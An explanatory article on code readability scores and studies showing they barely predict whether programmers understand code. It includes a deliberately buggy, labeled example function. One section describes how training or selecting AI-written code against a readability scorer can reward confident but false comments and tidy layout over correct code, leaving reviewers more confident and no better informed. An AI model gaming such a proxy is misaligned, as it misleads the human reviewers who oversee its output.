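# Optimizing AI-written code for readability scores instead of human understanding

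## What is the difference between code that looks readable and code that is understood?

Programmers read source code, the text of a computer program, to fix faults, add features, or decide whether to accept someone else's work. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, cites a field study of 78 professionals who spent about 58 percent of their time understanding programs, and a smaller study in which the figure was near 70 percent. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code*, observe that AI coding assistants have shifted programmers' effort from writing code toward understanding it, refining it and fitting it into existing code.

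Software can score how readable a piece of code looks. A company that builds an AI model can use the score to pick the model's best-looking output or to train the model to earn higher scores. This may not help the people who have to read the code, because code can look easy to read without being understood, and people can understand code that looks hard to read. Everyday speech blurs this distinction.

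### Readability, comprehension and perceived understanding

Readability is how easy code looks to read, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer define it as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand," a definition that later work often cites. They had 120 students rate short fragments of code from one to five. The fragments averaged 7.7 lines and were shown without the surrounding program, and the students were not asked what the code did. Feitelson (2021) argues in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that these ratings are closer to comprehensibility, because the instructions asked about ease of understanding, and that "readability" should refer only to recognizing the words and structure on the page. Under either label, the ratings record the students'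 impressions of the code, and readability scores try to predict such impressions.

Comprehension is whether a reader knows what the code does. Wyrich treats it as a matter of degree and distinguishes between working out what the code does, what it should do, and what its author meant by it. Much of the difficulty in checking code comes from differences between what it does and what it should do.

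Perceived understanding is a reader's own report of having understood. Wyrich illustrates it with a museum visitor who looks at a canvas of printed code for half a minute, enjoys its rhythm, declares "Now I understand!" and walks on. Scalabrino and colleagues tested such claims by having 63 students and professionals read Java methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), say whether they had understood them, and answer three questions about each. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reuses the data, which cover 440 readings. Readers claimed to understand in 304 of the readings, but in 227 of those they got at least one question wrong. The 227 falls to 89 if two right answers out of three are enough to pass. Scalabrino and colleagues use the term deceptiveness for code that readers claim to understand but then fail the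 test on. Feitelson also doubts that questions about what a variable name means or what a function call is for reflect a full understanding of the code.

### A tidy function with an error in it

Here is an invented example in Python. The function should add up a shop's sales from a start date to an end date, including both dates.

```python
def total_sales(daily_sales, first_day, last_day):
    """Return total sales from first_day to last_day, inclusive."""
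    running_total = 0

    # Visit every day in the period, including the last one.
    for day in range(first_day, last_day):
        running_total += daily_sales[day]

    # Return the completed total.
    return running_total
```

The sentence in triple quotes is a docstring, which describes the function for human readers. The lines that begin with `#` are comments, which Python ignores. The names are clear and the layout is neat, but the loop never reaches the last day because `range(first_day, last_day)` stops one short of its second value. If the shop sold 10, 20, 30 and 40 on days 0 to 3, the total for days 1 to 3 should be 90, but the function returns 50. For a single day it returns zero. The comment above the loop is wrong, and a reader who trusts it has no reason to work out what `range` does.

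A plainer version gets the sum right:

```python
def total(s, a, b):
    t = 0
    for d in range(a, b + 1):
        t += s[d]
    return t
```

Most people who rated the two versions at a glance would probably prefer the first, with good reason, because its names are informative. A reader of the second must guess what `s`, `a` and `b` stand for. The best version would keep the names and add the `+ 1`. But a rater can reward everything attractive about the first function without looking at the one expression that determines whether the total is correct.

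Real code can mislead in the same way without anyone intending it. Feitelson describes an experiment he ran with Avidan on six functions from utility libraries. Some participants saw the original variable names, and others saw names such as `a`, `b` and `c`. For three of the functions, the names made no significant difference to the time people needed, and every mistake was made by someone reading the original names.

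The evidence on comments is less settled. In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, Börstler and Paech (2016) gave 104 students Java methods with useful comments, comments that merely repeated the code, or no comments. The comments changed how readable the students found the code but made no significant difference to how well they could fill gaps in it afterward. The readability ratings had no significant relationship with that performance either. However, FORRT's replication atlas entry of the same title lists a 2024 replication by Sampaio and Sampaio in which comprehension did differ between the comment variants.

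### How researchers measure comprehension

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they give people a task and record how well they do. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) maps 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019. The most common task was answering questions, used in 33 papers, followed by predicting a program's output (26) and summarizing the code (22). Finding a bug was the task in only seven.

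Some questions about code test understanding better than others. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, sorted 111 questions from earlier studies and found that 30 concerned the form of the code, such as how many loops it has. A reader can see that `total_sales` has one loop and still miss the error. Questions about behavior test more understanding, but writing good ones for every new piece of code takes work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people who programmed with chatbots or coding agents, a language model wrote questions about the participants' own code, some testing recall and others reasoning. The researchers checked 40 of the reasoning questions by hand and found that all the answer keys were correct, although in one case the model had picked out the wrong function.

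Predicting output has the advantage of a definite right answer, but Feitelson points out that a person can trace the code one instruction at a time, as the computer would, without understanding what it is for. Someone who traces `total_sales` carefully will correctly predict 50 and may never notice that the shop wanted 90. One remedy is to take the code away before asking the question.

Finding bugs comes closest to what a reviewer does, but readers can find some bugs without understanding the code. They can spot a syntax error by scanning the text, but to notice that something is missing, they need a prior idea of what the code should do. Feitelson therefore counts only errors of meaning as a real test of understanding. Even then, finding one bug is weak evidence that the reader would have found another.

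Time is the measure of understanding with the best recent support. Arvan and colleagues asked five professional engineers to rank eight Java methods by difficulty over three anonymous rounds, then recorded 14 measures as 44 students worked through the same methods. The time students took to predict an output agreed best with the engineers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The students' ratings of how hard the code was to understand had a correlation of 0.50. Accuracy on questions about syntax had a correlation of −0.37, so if anything it ran opposite to what would be expected of a good measure. With only eight methods, just the top five measures had statistically significant correlations.

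The engineers ranked how hard the code was, but a reader can finish easy-looking code quickly and still be wrong about it. Feitelson describes an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which people took slightly longer on loops that counted down, but made more mistakes on loops with an unusual start or end. The suggested explanation was that time reflects difficulty and mistakes reflect surprise. `total_sales` might well seem easy if judged only by how long people take to read it.

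Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, but it cannot establish whether they believed what they read. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of 20 students across 12 Java snippets, with and without comments. Comments drew up to 23 percent of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The students rated the comments as helpful, yet the effect on their performance ranged from a 30 percent drop to a 34 percent gain, depending on the snippet.

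Brain imaging detects mental effort and active brain regions, but it also doesn't show whether the reader reached the right conclusion. Researchers have to compare the signal with a baseline, a task that represents normal activity. Bergum, Peitek and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Influence of the Baseline in Neuroimaging Experiments on Program Comprehension* that experiments have used different baselines, with unclear consequences. *RTMS* (2026), which describes a system for helping students debug, rules out brain imaging as impractical in live programming settings.

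According to Wyrich, the few studies that compare common measures of comprehension overwhelmingly find that they do not correlate. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) adds that a study might have reached a different conclusion with a different measure. A claim that some change "improves understanding" therefore means little until one knows which task the readers did. The most useful tasks for checking code are those where a reader who relies on how the code looks gives the wrong answer.

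### Code review, and what happens when a model aims at a score

In code review, a second person reads a change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back before it joins a program that others rely on. When the author is an AI model, this puts a person between the model's output and the running system. The reviewer can stop an ordinary mistake, a security hole, or a function that does something nobody asked for, whatever led the model to write it. Automatic tests help, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. For example, `total_sales` would pass a test on any period whose last day had no sales. Reviewers can catch what the tests miss only to the extent that they understand the code, and those who don't understand it may approve code that is wrong.

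The score a developer uses to steer a model can come from several kinds of tool. A readability model predicts how people would rate a piece of code. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare code. A static analyzer inspects code without running it and lists violations of fixed rules.

The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n candidates, the scorer grades each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If a scorer gives `total_sales` 0.9 and the plain version 0.4, the developer ships `total_sales`, which contains the error. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It uses the score as a reward and repeatedly adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore lead the model to write things it rarely wrote before, including quirks that happen to score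 well, while selection is limited to what the model already writes. If the scorer also ran a good set of tests, the faulty function would lose points and the danger would shrink.

A readability score is a proxy for understanding, which is hard to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stood for once people aim at it. Some changes that raise the score, such as replacing `s` with `daily_sales`, could well help a reader see what the code does. Others, such as adding a confident comment above a faulty loop, could make the reader more certain but no better informed. When a model learns to produce code that scores higher, readers may therefore understand the code better or only feel more confident that they do.

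## How is a readability model built, and what does it learn?

A readability model starts from code fragments that people have rated. A program measures features of each fragment, such as line length, and a statistical method finds which features tend to go with high ratings. The model can score code that nobody has rated. Buse and Weimer built the first general model of this kind, presented it in 2008 and extended it in 2010. Later models use the same basic method.

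### Buse and Weimer's model

Buse and Weimer's 100 fragments came from five open-source Java projects. A program picked them, and each held exactly three simple statements, such as an assignment or a function call, along with any comments, blank lines or loop headers in between. No fragment ran across two methods. Tenny had earlier tested how well people understood several versions of a larger program, but Buse and Weimer thought that design was too coarse to show which features mattered. They wanted ratings to differ because of small, local details, so they chose fragments that would "eliminate context and complexity to a large extent."

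The 120 students, two-thirds of them in first- or second-year courses, all rated the same fragments in the same order, giving 12,000 ratings on the one-to-five scale. Buse and Weimer told them in the help text to go by their own estimation, and gave no formal definition of readability because they wanted the students' unguided intuitions.

They then averaged the ratings of each fragment. The averages fell into two clusters, with a natural dividing line at 3.14. Fragments below the line were labeled "less readable" and the rest "more readable." The model's only task is to predict that label. Nobody recorded the students' reasons for their ratings, so the model doesn't use them.

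The model makes its prediction from 25 numbers that a program can compute from the text. They include the average and maximum line length, the number of names per line, the depth of indentation, and counts of commas, parentheses, blank lines, comments, loops and comparison operators. Buse and Weimer tried ten standard classifiers and chose a Bayesian one, which uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a fragment belongs to the "more readable" group. That probability is the readability score. To test the classifiers, they split the fragments into ten groups, trained on nine, predicted the labels of the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The best classifiers labeled 75 to 80 percent of the fragments correctly.

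Buse and Weimer also tested each feature alone to see which best predicted the ratings. The average number of names per line was the strongest predictor. Average line length had 96 percent as much predictive power, the number of comments had 33 percent, and average name length had none. Code with short lines, few names per line, and more blank lines tended to get higher ratings, and blank lines were a stronger predictor than comments. The result for name length doesn't show whether informative names help, since no feature measured that. Buse and Weimer suggest that programmers tend to add comments to code that is already hard to read, which cancels out the comments' benefit.

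The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings, while the typical student's own ratings had a correlation of 0.55. Buse and Weimer conclude that the model is "just as good" as a human, but the comparison shows only that it predicts the average opinion of 120 students better than one student's ratings do. The model was fitted to that average, whereas the students were giving their own opinions and had no reason to guess what the others would say.

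The scores were somewhat related to code quality. Across a dozen projects, functions that programmers had last changed to fix a bug tended to score as less readable. When the testing tool JUnit adopted a new design, its average readability fell sharply and the number of suspected defects per line rose. But the programmers in these projects were not trying to raise a readability score. Buse and Weimer warn that their model describes existing code and can't be read as advice on how to improve it. They point out that blank lines go with high ratings, but adding five after every line of a program would not necessarily make people rate it higher.

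### A three-term formula and a worked score

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, objected that 25 features are too many for 100 fragments. By a common rule of thumb, a sample of that size supports five to ten. They refitted the same ratings with only three features and got better predictions. Their formula is short enough to work out by hand:

```text
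z = 8.87 − 0.033 × V + 0.40 × Lines − 1.5 × Entropy
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The second line turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. V is Halstead's volume, a 1970s measure of how much content the code holds. It equals N × log₂ n, where N is the total number of operators and operands (roughly, the symbols and the things they act on) and n is the number of different ones. Entropy measures how varied the characters are. If p is the share of the text a character makes up, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the different characters, so a text that repeats one character has zero entropy. In this formula, the score falls as content and variety increase, and rises when the same content is spread over more lines.

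Here is a Java version of the loop in `total_sales`, which again stops one day too early.

```java
int total = 0;
for (int day = first; day < last; day++) {
    total += sales[day];
}
return total;
```

If every word and symbol counts as one operator or operand, the fragment has 31 of them, 20 of which are distinct, so V is 31 × log₂ 20, or about 134. The fragment has five lines, and its 99 characters, including spaces and line breaks, have an entropy of 4.15. So z = 8.87 − 4.42 + 2.00 − 6.23 = 0.22, and the score is 0.55. Tools differ in what they count as an operator, so another tool might give a somewhat different starting score. None of the changes in the table below affects V, assuming comments don't count toward it.

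| Change to the original fragment | Lines | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 4.15 | 0.55 |
| Correct the mistake by replacing `<` with `<=` | 5 | 4.16 | 0.55 |
| Add the false comment `// Include the last day.` above the loop | 6 | 4.31 | 0.60 |
| Add a blank line before and after the loop | 7 | 4.15 | 0.74 |
| Add a blank line after every line | 10 | 4.14 | 0.90 |

Correcting the mistake lowers the score by about 0.003 because the extra character makes the text slightly more varied. The false comment raises the score, and double-spacing the code raises it most, even though the program still gives the wrong total. The double-spaced version is an ordinary input, since the fragments the students rated ran from four to 11 lines.

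Posnett and colleagues don't claim that their formula captures the essence of readability, and they caution against applying it blindly to any piece of code. The formula gives the number of lines a positive weight because, among the rated fragments, the same amount of content looked less crowded when it was spread over more lines. But they also hoped programmers would act on the score, and they recommended a simple model partly because people can respond to it more easily. With this model, the easiest way to raise the score is to add line breaks.

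Both models also have trouble with longer code. When Posnett and colleagues ran them on Lucene, a search library, the model using Buse and Weimer's features classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. The three-term formula still separated long functions into readable and unreadable ones, but nobody had rated those functions, so there was no way to check its results.

### Adding names and comments

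Neither model considered what the words in the code meant. Dorn began to address this by counting how many names consisted of dictionary words. Dorn also added features for how code looks on a screen, such as the share of the area that comments fill, and collected ratings from more than 5,000 people on 360 longer fragments. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017) went further in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, adding a set of features based on the vocabulary of names and comments.

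One of these features measures how much the comments and names share terms, by dividing the number of shared terms by the number of different terms in both. Others measure whether the words in names are in a dictionary, how specific they are, and how many meanings they have. Textual coherence compares the vocabulary of different blocks of code, on the theory that blocks about the same thing will use the same words. A related feature groups similar lines and counts the groups to estimate how many concepts the code deals with. The most useful text feature was the readability of the comments, measured with the Flesch formula for English prose, which gives higher scores to short sentences and short words.

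These features bring the model closer to what a reader gets from the page, but they don't measure whether a comment is true. The false comment "Include the last day" and the accurate comment "Exclude the last day" would give a reader opposite beliefs about the program, yet they score the same. Each shares "last" and "day" with the names in the loop. Leaving out "the", each comment and those names together contain six different terms, so the agreement is one-third. Each comment also has four words and, by Scalabrino and colleagues' method of counting vowel groups, six syllables, which gives a Flesch score of about 76.

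Scalabrino and colleagues trained and tested models on Buse and Weimer's ratings, Dorn's, and a new set of their own, which covered 200 complete Java methods. They invited 30 students to rate the methods, but the job took at least two hours and only nine finished. Across all three sets, a model with every available feature labeled 84 percent of the fragments correctly, compared with 77 percent for Buse and Weimer's features, 72 percent for Posnett's, and 77 percent for the text features alone.

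Combining the two kinds of feature helps because they make different mistakes. *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features*, an earlier version of the work by Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, gives an example of each kind of mistake. Raters found one method unreadable, but the text features classified it as readable because its comments were easy to read and used the same words as the code. The layout features penalized its 146-character line. The other method had a 193-character line, and the layout features classified it as unreadable. Raters found it readable, probably because its names can be read almost like sentences.

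The combined model depends little on meaning, as an experiment with absurd names shows. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, renamed the variables and methods in 12 Java classes (units that group related methods) after vegetables and spices. For four of the classes, the score from Scalabrino's model changed by less than 2.5 percent, and one of those scores went up, since a name like "potato" is still a dictionary word with a specific meaning. A fifth class lost 13 percent. Removing the comments had a larger effect, lowering the scores of 11 classes by between 5 and 41 percent and raising the other by 11 percent.

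### Neural models

In all of these models, a researcher decides in advance what to measure, but neural networks can find their own patterns in the raw code. Simões and Venson describe how Mi and colleagues developed this approach over three networks. The first took in code as a grid of numbers, one for each character, much as an image-recognition program takes in pixels. The second added the code's keywords and its syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. The third combined the character grid with a language model's representation of the words and a screenshot of the code. The structure in the character grid contributed most to its predictions, and the screenshot contributed least.

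*Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports that the third network outperformed the older models on the combined ratings of Buse and Weimer, Dorn, and Scalabrino. The inputs had become much richer, but the ratings were the same. Mi and colleagues did change how the ratings were turned into labels, calling the bottom quarter of the averages unreadable, the top quarter readable, and the rest neutral.

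Hand-picked features are still in use. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built a model to score code by recent AI systems. They pooled 61 features from the four earlier families, trained on Dorn's 360 fragments, and reached 77.5 percent accuracy with the best 25. When they chose features using Scalabrino and colleagues' method, they got 72.8 percent, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues had reported 83.9 percent on the same fragments. Each team wrote its own software to measure the features, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 11-point gap suggests that a readability model's accuracy depends a good deal on how it is built and tested.

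### How much do raters agree?

Better inputs can't settle the right score when raters disagree. One of Buse and Weimer's fragments is four lines long, with no indentation, an unclosed bracket, and names such as `jj_scanpos`. Posnett and colleagues could not explain why the students' average score for it was low. It had little content for its size, so their formula should have rated it well. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fragment as an example of controversial code, which some students had given a five and others a one. Vitale and colleagues suspect that some students rewarded its brevity while others marked down its layout and names.

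To find out how much this matters, they sorted individual ratings into unreadable (one or two), neutral (three) and readable (four or five). They then imagined an ideal general model that always gives the label most raters chose. No model that gives everyone the same answer could be expected to do much better. They measured how well it predicted each person's ratings using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. The ideal model averaged only 0.53 on Scalabrino's ratings and 0.39 on Buse and Weimer's. Scalabrino's actual model got 0.39 and 0.30 on the same two sets.

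One remedy is to fit a model to each person. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, three code fragments with one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. Its predictions were slightly worse on average than those of Scalabrino's model, which used no information about the person. The result doesn't rule out personalized scores, because three examples are very few and a newer model might learn more from them.

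The ratings were part of the problem. Vitale and colleagues drew 384 pairs of fragments from each dataset, with both fragments in a pair rated by the same person, and looked for any rational explanation of the two ratings. They accepted reasons they disagreed with, such as a preference for less descriptive names, but still judged 32 percent of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's data and 23 percent of those from Scalabrino's to be inconsistent. In one pair, a student had rated one fragment neutral and a very similar one readable. These assessments were also subjective, and the two main assessors disagreed on 6 percent of the Buse and Weimer pairs and 15 percent of the Scalabrino pairs.

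Averaging removes much of this noise. If one student clicks carelessly, 119 others dilute the effect, and a large group's average can be steady even when its members often disagree. This is why a general model can predict group averages fairly well but individual ratings badly. But averaging only cancels errors when some ratings are too high and others too low. If most raters see clear names and a confidently worded comment but miss that a loop stops a day early, their average will be too high, and adding more raters would only increase confidence in it.

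The same limit applies however much of the code a model takes in. A neural network that reads every character can detect the difference between `<` and `<=`, but it learns to use that difference only if people rated the two versions differently. Posnett and colleagues note that Buse and Weimer's students did not have to recall the code or work with it. Each student's rating from one to five counted equally toward the label, whether the student had traced every step or only glanced at the layout. Training fits the model to people's opinions of how the code looks, and it would work just as well if none of them had understood the code. Whether the ratings track understanding is a separate, empirical question.

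## Do readability scores predict whether people understand the code?

The main study comparing a readability score with tests of understanding found almost no connection between them. Later studies found that other code metrics were more strongly linked to how long people spend on code and how hard they think it is, but only weakly linked to whether they answer questions about it correctly.

Code can score well for readability and still be hard to understand, partly because it can depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues describe four lines of Java that fetch a website's cookies, write them to a log and attach them to a request. The lines are short and the names are meaningful, so readability models would rate them well. But a reader who has never used the library can't tell whether `getCookie(url)`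 might return nothing, fail with an error or have a side effect.

### 121 metrics and three questions

Scalabrino and colleagues published their study in 2017 with 46 participants, then an extended version in 2019 with 63. Thirteen of the 63 were professional developers and the rest were students, mostly undergraduates. The code came from ten real Java systems, including a mail client and a database engine. From each system, the researchers chose five methods of about 30 to 70 lines that differed as much as possible on the metrics they were testing. This makes a negative result more informative, because a metric can't predict anything if all the code scores alike.

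Each participant used a web application to read up to eight methods, and could also open related classes and search the internet. For each method, they clicked a button to say whether they understood it. If they said they did, the application hid the method and asked three questions: what a name in the code meant (for example, what "CMS" stands for), what one of the other methods it called did, and why it used some outside component, such as a database library. Participants who said they could not understand the method scored zero and saw no questions. The study collected 444 readings, about nine per method.

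Of the 121 metrics, 105 described the code, 11 described its documentation, and five covered the reader's experience and how widely programmers use the code's libraries. The full set included the features used in the readability models of Buse and Weimer, Posnett, Dorn, and Scalabrino, and the score from Scalabrino's combined model. Removing near-duplicates left 73 metrics.

The researchers compared each metric with the results using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. To calculate it, take every pair of readings and check whether the one with the higher metric value also has the higher result. Setting ties aside, tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A tau of 0.16 means that 58 percent of pairs agree and 42 percent disagree, which is only a little better than tossing a coin. These were the strongest correlations for each result:

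| Result | Metric with the strongest correlation | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to have understood | Length of the longest line | −0.13 |
| Claim to have understood (tied) | Reader's years of Java experience | 0.13 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | Textual coherence | −0.16 |
| Time taken before claiming to understand | Irregular use of conditionals | 0.11 |
| Correct answers and time combined | Irregular use of conditionals | −0.16 |
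| Claim to understand, but at least two wrong answers | Layout of literal values | 0.11 |

By the usual threshold of 0.3, none of the 73 metrics had a medium correlation with any of the results, and 51 did not reach even 0.1. Claiming to understand the code correlated with features such as shorter lines, shorter names and better documentation of the methods called. Correct answers correlated with features such as fewer parameters and more regular use of conditionals.

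Contrary to expectation, readers tended to give slightly fewer correct answers about code with higher textual coherence, the measure of shared vocabulary in Scalabrino's readability model. This is too little evidence to conclude that coherence does harm, because the researchers calculated 365 correlations on only 50 methods, and a few of so many correlations are likely to be misleading.

The measure of correct answers is also flawed because it mixes knowledge with confidence. Readers who said they did not understand the code automatically scored zero, so a cautious reader who could have answered two questions scored lower than a confident one who answered one. Java experience had a correlation of 0.13 with both claims of understanding and correct answers, and the first correlation may explain part of the second.

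Four of the five experienced developers the team interviewed named readability as a factor in understanding code, and all five named the quality of identifiers. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a working day without affecting their performance on a single method, but their experiment could not detect such an effect. It does show that none of these metrics, including the readability score, could replace testing whether a particular person had understood a particular method.

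### Do the metrics work better together?

Trockman and colleagues replied in 2018 that understanding might depend on several features at once. They reanalyzed the 324 readings from the first version of the study with a form of regression that combines many metrics and drops those that add little. Some features of the code's structure and documentation had small but statistically significant correlations with understanding. They also built a classifier to separate readings with at least two correct answers from the rest. Given one reading of each kind, it ranked them in the right order 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They concluded that a useful metric was feasible but would need more data.

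With the larger dataset, Scalabrino and colleagues raised the 64 percent to 72 percent. They still judged the result too weak to use because their best model put 33 percent of the readings in the wrong group. Predictions of a reader's score were off by about one question in three. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average was 143 seconds.

These figures probably overstate how well the code metrics predict understanding. For at least five of the six results the researchers tried to predict, the selected features included the reader's Java experience, which a readability score doesn't include. They also tested each model by leaving out one reading at a time, so the training data still contained about eight other people's readings of the same method, which wouldn't exist for newly written code.

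Trockman's reply shows that a combination of code features carries some information about whether people understand the code, so the original result doesn't mean those features are irrelevant. But the combination that best predicts correct answers need not be the one that best predicts ratings, and the readability models were trained only on ratings.

### Readers who wrongly thought they had understood

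The same data show how often readers who claimed to understand the code could answer questions about it. The table in De Silva and colleagues covers 440 of the 444 readings. Readers got no answers right in 153 of them, one in 72, two in 138 and all three in 77. They claimed to understand in 304 readings, and the other 136 automatically scored zero. The remaining 17 zero scores came from readings in which the reader claimed to understand but got every answer wrong.

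| Correct answers after a claim to understand | Readings | Expected if every reading had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77 | 78 |
| 2 | 138 | 134 |
| 1 | 72 | 77 |
| 0 | 17 | 15 |

Of the 304 claims, 227 (75 percent) were followed by at least one wrong answer (the last three rows), and 89 (29 percent) were followed by at least two (the last two rows). Which figure better describes deceptiveness depends on what counts as understanding. Scalabrino and colleagues regard three correct answers as necessary for full understanding, but used the looser standard of two out of three in most of their analysis.

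Readers who claimed to understand answered 579 of their 912 questions correctly, or 63.5 percent. The right-hand column of the table shows the scores we would expect if every reading had that same chance on every question, and the actual scores match it almost exactly. This makes one person's score on one method weak evidence of what that person understood. A test this noisy would also weaken any correlation with a code metric, even a good one. Readers may still have differed in how well they understood, because some questions were probably harder than others, which would narrow the spread of scores and could hide real differences.

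The overall rate is more reliable because it rests on hundreds of answers. People who said they understood a method missed more than a third of the questions about it. It is less clear what they failed to understand. Someone who followed every step of a method might still miss a question about what "CMS" stands for. The questions could also be too easy, as Feitelson suspected of questions about names and function calls. The figures of 75 and 29 percent therefore apply only to these questions and don't measure how often programmers would miss a bug.

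The interviews show in more detail how a developer can wrongly claim to understand code. One method used in the interviews was `processChar`, from an expense-tracking app. Survey participants had spent the longest on it, yet two of them had still wrongly claimed to understand it. Three of the five developers interviewed said they understood it, but when the interviewer asked for a precise description, one of the three realized he didn't know why the method contained a loop. One developer found the names clear, while another disliked them. One also thought the nested conditions were simple, while another thought they made the method hard to follow.

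Another method had the worst results in the survey. Four of the five people couldn't work it out in the time they were willing to spend. Two of the five still called it understandable, including the one who had worked it out and another who had only a rough idea of it.

Code metrics were little help in finding such cases. Under the looser standard, the best model for predicting false claims was correct for 31 percent of the readings it flagged and caught 51 percent of the false claims. The 121 metrics cover most of what the older readability models measure, so those models probably wouldn't be much help in filtering out misleading code automatically either.

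### Time, opinions and correct answers

Most of Scalabrino's metrics were designed for purposes such as measuring size or predicting ratings. SonarSource, which makes static analyzers, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Its tools report the metric to many developers by default.

The metric adds one point for each loop, condition or other break in a program's straight-line flow, and further points for nesting. A loop inside a loop inside a condition scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while the same three structures placed one after another score 3. Names, comments and layout don't affect the score. The `total_sales` function scores 1 for its single loop, and correcting its error would not change that.

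SonarSource first evaluated the metric by checking whether developers on 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged, which they did 77 percent of the time. The company's paper argued that developer response was the most important measure of success, but the fix rate shows only that developers accepted the warnings. They may have found the revised code no easier to understand.

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested whether the Cognitive Complexity metric predicts how hard code is to understand. They used data from ten earlier experiments, with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Roughly half of the evaluations were Buse and Weimer's readability ratings. The researchers then averaged the results for each piece of code, correlated the averages with Cognitive Complexity, and pooled the correlations across experiments.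 If the metric works, code with higher scores should take longer to understand, receive lower ratings for ease, and lead to fewer correct answers.

| Measure | Experiments | Pieces of code | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

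All three pooled correlations have the expected sign, but they differ greatly in size. Squaring each one gives a rough estimate of how much variation Cognitive Complexity accounts for, which is about 29 percent for time, 8 percent for ratings and less than 2 percent for correct answers. In at least one experiment, people gave more correct answers about the more complex code.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend longer on difficult code and so still get the right answer. The metric would then reflect the effort of understanding rather than the outcome. This explanation fits the strong result for time, but it assumes that readers notice the difficulty and have the extra time.

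The time correlation is far higher than any in Scalabrino's study, partly because the two teams calculated their correlations differently. Scalabrino's team used individual readings, in which differences between people hide much of the code's effect. The time correlation uses averages, which remove most of those differences. The pooled data also consist largely of simple code, since only two of the ten experiments included anything above 15, the level at which SonarSource's tool warns that a function is too complex. The metric might do better or worse on the complex code it is meant to flag.

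Cognitive Complexity also seems to add little to older metrics. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure*, Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) used the same data to compare it with traditional measures such as number of lines, nesting depth and Halstead's measures. Cognitive Complexity correlated with understanding about as well as these did, and prediction models that included it were almost exactly as accurate as models that left it out.

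### How much depends on the reader?

Understanding, like readability ratings, may vary too much between people for one score to predict it for everyone. Two small experiments with the same code gave opposite results.

In the first paper, *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (2023), Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto asked three master's students with similar experience to fix bugs in 28 Java methods. Each method came with tests, so the students knew when they had succeeded. Fixing a bug was usually trivial once they had found it, so the time taken mostly reflected how long they needed to understand the code. All three fixed every bug they were assigned, so time was the only measure of understandability. Models based on up to four code metrics predicted that time with an average error of about 30 percent.

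*A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven undergraduates in Cyprus and this time found no correlation between the metrics and either time or success. The two best models had average errors of 42 and 48 percent, counting only the bugs that students fixed. One student fixed a method that three others failed on. Where several students fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest.

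The replication team concluded that a programmer's skill matters much more than the code, and that the code's effect shows up only among people of similar ability. They looked again at Scalabrino's data and found the same wide spread in success rates and times. But a correlation can't be established with three students or ruled out with seven. The students in the replication also reported their own times, and the team relied largely on plots to judge that there was no correlation.

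Scalabrino's own figures support the milder conclusion that the reader and the code matter about equally, as measured by variance in test scores. The average variance was 0.13 between people reading the same method and 0.12 between methods read by the same person.

Readers may also differ in which parts of the code they read. Kapitsaki and colleagues describe experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues in which comments tended to help novices, but not experienced programmers, understand code. The experienced programmers said they had skipped the comments because comments can't be trusted. A model that gives commented code a higher score might therefore predict a benefit that only novices get, and its single score could not show that difference.

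### Comparing two pieces of code

De Silva and colleagues argue that part of the problem is what models are trained to predict. A person's rating or test score is noisy, and a model trained to predict it learns the noise. They proposed predicting instead which of two pieces of code people would understand better, because the order of two measurements may be right even if both are somewhat off.

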